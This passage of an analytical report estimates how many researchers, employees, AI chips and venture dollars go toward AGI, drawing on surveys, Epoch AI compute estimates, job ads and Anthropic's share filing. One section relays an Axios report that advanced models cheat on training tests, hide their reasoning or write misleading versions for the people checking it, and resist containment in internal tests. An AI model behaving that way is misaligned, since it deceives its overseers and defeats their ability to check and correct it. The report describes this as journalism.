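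Other surveys have asked researchers when AI might outperform humans. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that such answers change substantially with the wording of the question, and that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

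### Who answered the surveys

All three samples lean heavily towards universities. Of the 303 people in the survey by Højer and colleagues, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, including some who did both. In AAAI's survey, 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. In the UCL survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The results are therefore much better evidence about academics than about the companies that train frontier models.

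Surveying more people from those companies would probably raise the share who aim at AGI, but not by much unless their staff make up a large part of the field. Suppose 15% of ordinary researchers want to build AGI and 90% of the staff at frontier developers do. If those staff are 5% of all AI researchers, the overall share is just under 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a survey could miss most of the frontier companies and still give a fair picture of the field, though it would be a poor guide to who is shaping the technology.

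Not all researchers in industry share the views of AI companies' leaders either. In the UCL survey, researchers who worked in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

The low response rate is another weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who *started* the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis includes 4,260, or about 4.3% of those invited. A sample of thousands removes most random error, but the results could still be biased if the other 95.7% differ from those included. They may have been less interested in AGI, or busier. The team acknowledges that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

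AAAI's respondents could also choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (mainly robots). Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with 160 people answering, around a third of the total. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people, and the 23% who put AGI first would be between 34 and 60 people. News reports that present these results as the view of "AI researchers" make the evidence sound stronger than it is.

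It's hard to say which way this self-selection skewed the results. People who find AGI exciting and people who find it irritating both have a reason to answer questions about it, while those who never think about it would have skipped to another theme. The survey may therefore make the field look more divided over AGI, and less indifferent to it, than it is.

The respondents were also unevenly spread across the world. More than half of AAAI's were in North America, and most of those who answered Højer and colleagues worked there or in north-western Europe. The UCL team reached people in 92 countries, but only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

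The surveys may have missed regional differences that appear in some interviews. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. A professor from China called the country's AI companies "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make some money. A doctoral student contrasted European views with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The paper treats these comparisons as speculative, and one professor's impression can't outweigh the stated AGI goals of Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But if the comparisons are even roughly right, a survey with more Chinese and European researchers would find fewer people who aim at AGI.

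### What may have changed since the surveys

The UCL paper is dated March 2026, but its responses come from the summer of 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Expectations seem to have moved since then. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* described a survey in which experts expected slower change than AI companies did. One of them wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some experts were saying superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. These experts are not a random sample, and news coverage favours people who have changed their minds over those who haven't. Still, the share who call AGI inevitable would probably be higher today than the 51%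 recorded in 2024.

Views on slowing down may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is hard to compare with AAAI's, where 70% opposed a pause, because the questions differed. "Slowing or stopping" is much easier to support than a halt, because it includes people who only want the leading companies to take a little longer. The newer question was also limited to frontier development, which an academic could agree to restrict without giving up any of their own work. Measuring how much opinion has changed would require asking the same question again of similar people. Some employees of AI companies also support having the option to slow down, and 1,171 of them signed *Pacing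 the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to pace automated AI development.

Goals probably change more slowly than expectations. A researcher can quickly revise a forecast after seeing a new model, but a research goal depends on training, funding and what an employer wants. The 16.2% is therefore probably less out of date than the 51%, although a new survey could show otherwise. Some researchers may have adopted AGI as a goal because it now looks achievable, and others may have dropped it because it now looks dangerous.

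### What published papers can add

Papers record what researchers do rather than what they tell a survey. To find people to invite to their survey, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors. Some develop AI methods, but others are scientists who use AI as a tool or social scientists who study its effects.

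In a field this large, a minority of researchers can still be tens of thousands of people. If 16.2% of those authors wanted to create intelligent technology, that would be about 27,000 people. This figure is very rough, because it applies a percentage from one sample to a different population, and because many respondents set a lower bar for "intelligent" than for AGI.

AAAI's report gives some idea of what the rest are doing. AGI is one of its 17 topics, which also include hardware, sustainability and robots. The report describes improving the factuality and trustworthiness of AI systems as "the single largest topic of AI research today". To improve factuality, researchers try to keep language models from making false statements by training them further on carefully chosen material, or by having them look up relevant documents before they answer.

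The share of papers about language models would be a poor measure of how many people want AGI. A method that stops a model from inventing court cases helps both law firms and OpenAI, but its author may have had only law firms in mind. At best, the share would set an upper limit on how many language-model researchers aim at AGI.

Counting papers that mention AGI would instead leave out researchers who, like Amodei, prefer another term, and include critics who use the term only to attack it. Company secrecy would distort both counts. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that, as companies come to dominate AI research, their interests will encourage secrecy and make it harder to hear from their researchers. The people most committed to AGI may therefore be among those who publish least about it.

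Academics also train people who go on to work at AI companies. AAAI observes that more and more AI researchers work in companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. One of its respondents complained that their students graduate and then do the opposite of what the world needs. A professor whose stated goal is to add to scientific knowledge can still have trained people who now work on AGI.

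### Whether AGI should be the field's goal

Some researchers think the field should reject the goal outright. In a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that AGI is such a contested concept that focusing on it makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

They argue, in part, that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement. The companies' differing definitions of AGI bear this out, and the survey by Højer and colleagues gives it some further support. About 45% of respondents believed that more than half of their peers would agree with their notion of intelligence, while 35% were unsure. Yet 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Without an agreed test, it is difficult to tell whether a new system brings researchers closer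 to the goal or is only a better product.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that generality lets researchers put off hard decisions. The makers of a program that detects tumours have to decide which tumours it should detect, in which patients, and how many mistakes a hospital can tolerate, while the makers of a system meant to do everything can postpone such decisions. The choice of goal also involves values, such as who should benefit and what work people should keep for themselves, which tend to be overlooked when the target is purely technical. They propose that the field pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines in choosing them.

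*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), which cites their article, concludes that position papers shift a research agenda when they give others something concrete to build on, test or contest. The call for specific goals meets this standard fairly well, since a research group can start following it immediately.

One reply is that AGI, or something very like it, was the field's goal from the start. When Müller and Bostrom invited the 100 most cited people in AI to take part in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), they asked about progress towards the field's "original goals of intelligent machines". AAAI's history of the field also supports this reply, describing reasoning as a core part of human intelligence and tracing research on it to the earliest AI programs, such as the Logic Theorist of 1956. On this view, today's companies have returned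 to the original goal, while researchers who specialise in areas such as tumours and traffic have moved away from it.

The history is accurate, but it doesn't determine what researchers should do now. Chemistry grew partly out of attempts to make gold, and chemists don't feel bound by that aim. The founders' goal of "intelligent machines" was also vaguer and more modest than a system that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Many people whom surveys count as AI researchers come from fields that never had this aim. Language researchers still argue about whether their subject is part of AI, and neuroscientists were studying brains long before anyone tried to imitate one.

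A better defence of the goal is that one general system might be the fastest way to cure diseases and design better batteries, in which case pursuing it is a way of pursuing those specific goals. Critics can point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has sped up science without being general. Much of this disagreement is about evidence, and the answer could differ from one problem to the next. The disagreement about values would remain even if general systems were faster for every problem, because their speed wouldn't settle who should choose the goals.

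The survey results are also a problem for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument that the field should stop treating AGI as its main goal. If only about one researcher in six wants to create intelligent technology, most of the field doesn't have that goal in the first place. Their argument makes more sense if the goal influences research through money and equipment rather than personal conviction. Most of the UCL respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. A researcher who only wants to build useful tools may still depend on an AGI company's models and study the problems that its grants pay for.

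## How many people and how much computing power the leading developers use

The surveys of AI researchers reached few people at the frontier developers. The most reliable employee count for one of these companies comes from Anthropic, which had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

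*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $106,920 a month. Dividing the quarterly bill by three months of that average again gives 5,300 people. This only weakly confirms the figure, because Kabir may have calculated the average from the same staff total.

Staff estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI have to rest on assumptions. Company-wide totals for Google, Meta and xAI's parent SpaceX wouldn't help much, since most of their employees don't work on frontier models. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) gives older figures of 770 employees for OpenAI and 300 for Anthropic. Anthropic has grown almost eighteenfold since then, so the old ratio between the two companies is a poor guide to OpenAI's size today.

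### How many of them do research

Job advertisements offer some evidence of what these employees do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the roles the leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier, and had become the largest category at both companies. Many of these jobs involve helping customers use AI in their businesses.

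The percentages represent small numbers of job openings. OpenAI had 21 openings to work on its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its listings. That implies about 700 openings in total, including around 50 in research.

Job vacancies are an imperfect guide to existing staff, as Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge, because one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. Vacancies probably also understate the share of current staff who do research, if the companies hired researchers first and salespeople later.

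Anthropic's growth suggests roughly how large this error could be. The company added about 4,360 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 12% of them were researchers, that is about 520 people. If all 940 earlier employees also did research and stayed, which is surely too generous, Anthropic would have about 1,460 researchers, or 28% of its staff. The share could be higher if research made up more of its hiring before March 2026, but something between 12% and 30% seems reasonable.

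The table shows the resulting estimate for the five developers. The low case assumes that each of the other four has half as many staff as Anthropic and that 7% of them do research, as in OpenAI's advertisements. The high case assumes that each of the four has twice as many staff as Anthropic and that 30% of staff at all five developers do research.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 5,300 | 5,300 |
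| Share in research | 12% | 30% |
| Anthropic's researchers | 636 | 1,590 |
| Staff at each of the other four (assumed) | 2,650 | 10,600 |
| Share in research | 7% | 30% |
| Researchers at the other four together | 742 | 12,720 |
| **Researchers at all five** | **about 1,400** | **about 14,300** |

One way to estimate the five companies' share of AI researchers is to compare their research staff with the 165,226 authors whose AI papers the University College London team collected for its survey. The companies' researchers would equal between 0.8% and 8.7% of that number, so even on the high estimate more than nine in ten would work elsewhere. Almost 90% of the high estimate comes from companies whose staff numbers are guesses.

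The papers used for the ratio stop in early 2024, while the staff total is from September 2026. If the field has grown since early 2024, the companies' real share is smaller. But leaving out authors who only use AI or study its effects would make the share larger. Some of the companies' researchers also publish nothing, so they are missing from the collection.

The estimate also excludes many people who contribute to frontier models, including engineers who keep the computing clusters running (unless their employer classes them as researchers) and people who write and label training data. xAI was advertising 27 jobs writing and labeling data in March 2026, while other developers mostly outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. The estimate also omits Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers.

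AI agents also do some of the research at OpenAI, so a small or shrinking research staff would be poor evidence that a company was doing less research.

These figures are more useful for testing whether "everyone" is trying to build superintelligence. Counting every employee in the high case, including cooks and accountants, gives about 48,000 people, or six in every million people alive. The high case for research is only about half the earlier, very rough figure of 27,000 authors who want to create intelligent technology, which suggests that many of them don't work for the companies best equipped to build it.

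### What the employees want

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems would help build better ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. This is good evidence of the company's plans but weak evidence of what its employees want.

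Much of the leading developers' daily work is ordinary business. On 6 December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted its employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users.

Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources say these models are far more powerful than anything the two companies have released, and are difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

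Models have learned to cheat on the tests researchers use to train them. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some of the employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would protect the public from some misuse, but it wouldn't end the pursuit of AGI, because a company could use a secret model to build its successor.

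The companies dispute that they will put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it accepted delays to an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and repeated that it may hold back even when this costs it money.

It is hard to say how common these doubts are. Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the many thousands of staff at the two companies, and some of the sources were outside the companies. People with grave concerns also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are content. A larger group, 1,171 employees of AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If all of them worked for the five developers, they would be between 2% and 7% of the staff assumed in the table. But they asked for the means to slow down, which is a milder request than an end to training, and many who agree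 with them may not have signed.

Few employees work mainly on safety. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, or about 2% to 25% of the research staff in the table. Whether they count as building AGI depends on what they work on, because making a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

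An employee who thinks training should stop but keeps working is contributing to AGI without supporting how the company pursues it. Such people may hope to make the work safer from the inside, or they may expect the company to replace them if they leave. Average pay of more than $100,000 a month, including stock, is another reason to stay. A head count therefore overstates how many people at these companies want to build AGI as fast as possible, though nobody has good evidence of the size of the gap.

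### From electricity to chips

Developers spend much more on computing power than on staff. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on staff, EconoTimes reports. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on staff, so the ratio of compute to staff spending rose from just under three to almost six.

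Companies rarely publish how many chips they use, so *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a May 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, starts with electricity. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing power of a mix of chips. A server with H100s needs 1,275 watts per chip. Networking and other equipment adds about 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts. If OpenAI used only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million of them.

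Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100. A fleet of only GB200s would contain about 909,000 chips and have the computing power of 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI's total computing power must therefore depend heavily on when it added capacity.

Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling a little earlier. For the two main generations at the end of 2025, this gives roughly three of the older chips for every two Blackwells, or about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The full model, which also allows for even older chips and for errors in the inputs, gives a central estimate of 1.74 million.

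The chip estimate depends partly on what OpenAI meant by power. Epoch AI thinks it most likely meant the power that the computing equipment draws, but gives a 10% chance that it meant the power for the whole building, including cooling. In that case, the number of chips would be lower, perhaps just over a million.

A separate calculation using different data supports the higher figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its spending rate at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from electricity.

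The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about a competitor. About half of Anthropic's capacity seems to consist of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the newest Nvidia chips, so 1.4 gigawatts comes to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which seems low if it had nearly three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

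### How much of the world's AI compute the five use

Epoch AI needed a world total to calculate these fleets' shares. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit or not yet installed. If chips take one quarter to enter use after sale, those in use at the end of December were the ones sold by the end of September, equivalent to about 16 million H100s. If they take two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million.

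OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are thus 11% of the world's working AI compute if chips start working one quarter after their sale is recorded, and 14% if they take two quarters. The actual delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But chipmakers may record a sale before the final customer has received the chips, which would make the total delay longer.

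In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a separate estimate for each company, with a range. These estimates still describe December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
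|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 4% |
| **Sum of central estimates** | **6,127,000** | | **38%** |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how their parent companies divide their chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in use and has indicated that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. That business rents computing to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which averages to 46% of Google's total,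 or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also considers a share as low as a third or as high as two-thirds plausible, which would give DeepMind between 1.1 million and 2.3 million.

A total of 38% is easily consistent with the conclusion from May. With a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total is about 5.6 million, or 47% of the world's 12 million, using Epoch AI's low estimates of how many of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. A longer delay means that fewer of those chips were running, so keeping the total at 6.1 million would overstate the share at 51%.

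These figures exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. At Epoch AI's high estimate, including them would add about a quarter to OpenAI's fleet and, with a two-quarter delay, bring the five developers' share to just over half. The five therefore probably account for under half, but their share would exceed half if several uncertain numbers were all at the high end.

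### What the rest runs

If the one-quarter delay is right, about ten million H100-equivalents were used for something else at the end of 2025. Some of the largest uses have little to do with AGI. Meta, for example, trains large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, these systems and Meta's other ordinary business used about 830,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI had in total.

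Epoch AI says some of the remainder likely goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and AI for images, sound, biology and robots. Many of these systems rely on the same technical advances as chatbots. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

Organisations that want AGI hold more than 38% of the world's AI compute, but how much more is unknown. The five companies behind that figure don't include the Chinese developers that say they want AGI, and Epoch AI knows little about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models.

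### Research and serving customers

Even the five use much of their compute to answer people's questions. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half to serve its products, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, a larger share went to research. Most of that year's research compute went to experiments, and less went to the final training of models that OpenAI released.

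Anthropic probably spent more than half of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The evidence for Google DeepMind is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of shared expenses in 2025, mostly for AI research, a little less than the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind was using the equivalent of around a million Nvidia H100 chips for research at the end of the year. Much of Alphabet's spending went to staff and data, so the estimate could easily be wrong.

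If OpenAI's even split applied to all five, they would have devoted about 3 million H100-equivalents to research and development, or 19% of the world's working AI compute. If two-thirds went to research, the share would be 26%. The leading developers were probably using roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI chips to improve their models at the end of 2025. Some of that research would have served narrower purposes, such as making a chatbot cheaper to run.

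The split may have shifted since, but company accounts don't show whether it has. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the quarter that ended in June 2026. That spending covers both training new models and serving customers, so the increase could mean that a larger share of the chips now serves customers, or that each of those chips earns more.

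Serving customers also supports the pursuit of AGI, because it brings in money for research. A company that controls the chips it rents can move them from customers to experiments, though doing so may lose it business. Developers have less freedom with chips that their cloud partners use to sell access to the models. The 19% is better understood as a snapshot of how the five were using their chips than as a limit on how much they could devote to research.

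### How fast the share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing power faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example in which both companies keep quadrupling their computing power every year and the world total keeps tripling.

Their share of the total would then grow by a third every year, from 20% to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI's figure of about 80% comes from the share shortly before the end of the fifth year. The share would pass 100% before the end of the sixth year, so growth at these rates cannot last that long.

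Several of the assumptions are generous. The starting share of 20% is the top of the 15% to 20% range estimated for the two companies at the end of 2025. Starting at 15% would give 63% after five years. Epoch AI cautions that two or three years of data are too few to establish a stable trend. Much of the world's compute is committed under long contracts, so the two companies can't simply take over what others are using.

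OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold. If its chips keep improving at the same rate as before, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic matched that pace while the world total kept tripling each year, the two companies' share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to about 34% in five years, whereas modestly faster growth would give them most of it.

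The evidence from 2026 still points to a rising share. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. That would last twenty years at its third-quarter rate of spending, so the commitments only make sense if the company expects to grow much larger. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Spending is an imperfect measure of how many chips a company uses, because the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026.

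The supply of chips is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If chip production grows faster than the example assumes, the two companies could keep quadrupling their compute without taking as large a share of the total.

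Once the leading developers used most of the world's AI compute, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its yearly spending on chips and data centres, which is already close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Even if two companies held 84% of the world's AI compute, everyone else could have more than they do today. In Epoch AI's example, the total grows 243-fold in five years, so the remaining 16% would be about 48 times what everyone else had at the start.

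## What investors are paying for and what they expect

OpenAI and Anthropic raised 43% of the venture capital invested in start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two, together about 43% of the $510 billion that Riley (2026) reports for the half-year in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates*.

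The investors behind these sums may want superintelligence, income from chatbots and coding tools, or just a higher price when they sell their shares.

### Where the money goes

Start-ups raised about $698 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). AI companies took a record 82.7% of the American part of this money (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). Worldwide, their share was almost two-thirds in the third quarter (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026).

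"AI companies" is a much wider group than companies that want AGI. Huxiu lists five deals that made up 73% of American venture funding in the first quarter. Two went to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Databricks, which *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) describes as mainly a data infrastructure company.

A narrower count would include only companies that say they want AGI or something beyond it. Four of these, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, raised $242 billion in a handful of deals, or about 35% of venture investment worldwide. That includes $20 billion for xAI in January and $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence in the third quarter. The real share is a little higher if smaller start-ups with the same aim also raised money.

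Much of the money came from the developers' suppliers. When OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its round in February, $50 billion came from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Rolfes. Amazon rents out data centres and Nvidia sells chips, so both can expect some of their investment to come back as sales. That gives them a good reason to invest whether or not OpenAI builds AGI. Huxiu describes cloud companies that tie their investments to long contracts for their services.

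The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data centres, spend even more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms put $380 billion into capital expenditure (buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) in 2025. Slides for the same study give $155 billion for 2022 and forecast $755 billion for 2026, which is more than all the world's start-ups raised in nine months. These totals include Amazon's warehouses and the computers Meta uses to choose advertisements, so they are a very loose upper limit on what the five firms spend on AGI.

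Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). These shares were only about 5% of the company. The price rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. It fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

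Anthropic had little immediate need for the money. It had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and in the first half of the year it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Customers have therefore paid for most of its work so far, while investors are funding future spending, including compute commitments several times larger than its cash.

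### What the companies tell investors

On the cover of its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. "Advanced AI" could mean a system smarter than any Nobel Prize winner or just a better coding tool, so an investor could agree with this purpose without being interested in superintelligence.

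Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that sold only office software would have no reason to include this warning.

Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings and counts 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem. In this reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission and to sound like a normal company. The word count does little to settle the disagreement,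 since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, needed 50,400 words for its risks, and modern filings may simply be long.

Anthropic's sales of its existing products have also grown very fast. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's tripled in a year to over $40 billion. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI's growth has since slowed. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune.

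A simple calculation shows how much this ordinary business would have to grow to justify Anthropic's share price. Suppose investors will eventually pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, and Anthropic keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. To be worth $1.75 trillion, it would need a yearly profit of $70 billion on revenue of $350 billion, which is about five times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world, but other companies have reached that size without superintelligence. Investors who want the shares to keep rising have to hope for more than this.

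OpenAI's projections would also fit a very successful ordinary company. In materials for its February funding round, which Rolfes cites, it projected revenue of $280 billion by 2030 and $600 billion of spending on computing by then. That revenue would be about 0.3% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, and AGI as OpenAI defines it could presumably earn far more. OpenAI may have kept its projections cautious because investors would punish it for missing them. Even so, investors could find the offer attractive without believing that AGI would arrive by 2030.

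In the PitchBook report, Rolfes scores AI companies on how efficiently they use capital, the quality of their revenue, their control over computing power, their governance, and how well they can hold off competitors. Progress towards AGI is not one of the five criteria. Databricks scores highest and OpenAI second-lowest, although investors valued OpenAI at more than six times as much.

### Safe Superintelligence as a bet on the aim alone

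Safe Superintelligence comes last, with 2.3 out of 10. It has no revenue, and it has said from the start that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Rolfes calls it "the pure research bet" and suggests limiting it to less than 1% of a portfolio.

Safe Superintelligence's backers can't be paying for current products, so its funding is the best available measure of how much investors will spend on the aim of superintelligence alone. The company raised $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, and another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The second round was about 0.7% of the world's venture funding in the first nine months of that year. Databricks raised the same amount in the same quarter, and Anthropic was then spending about that much on compute and infrastructure every six weeks.

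Even these investors don't need to think superintelligence is likely. A 2% chance of owning a company worth $1.6 trillion is worth $32 billion on average, before discounting for the wait. They could also make money without superintelligence. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, from November 2025, suggested that larger companies might buy start-ups that have famous founders but too few resources. An investor in Safe Superintelligence may therefore be betting on its researchers, or on another company wanting to acquire them.

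### What investors say they expect

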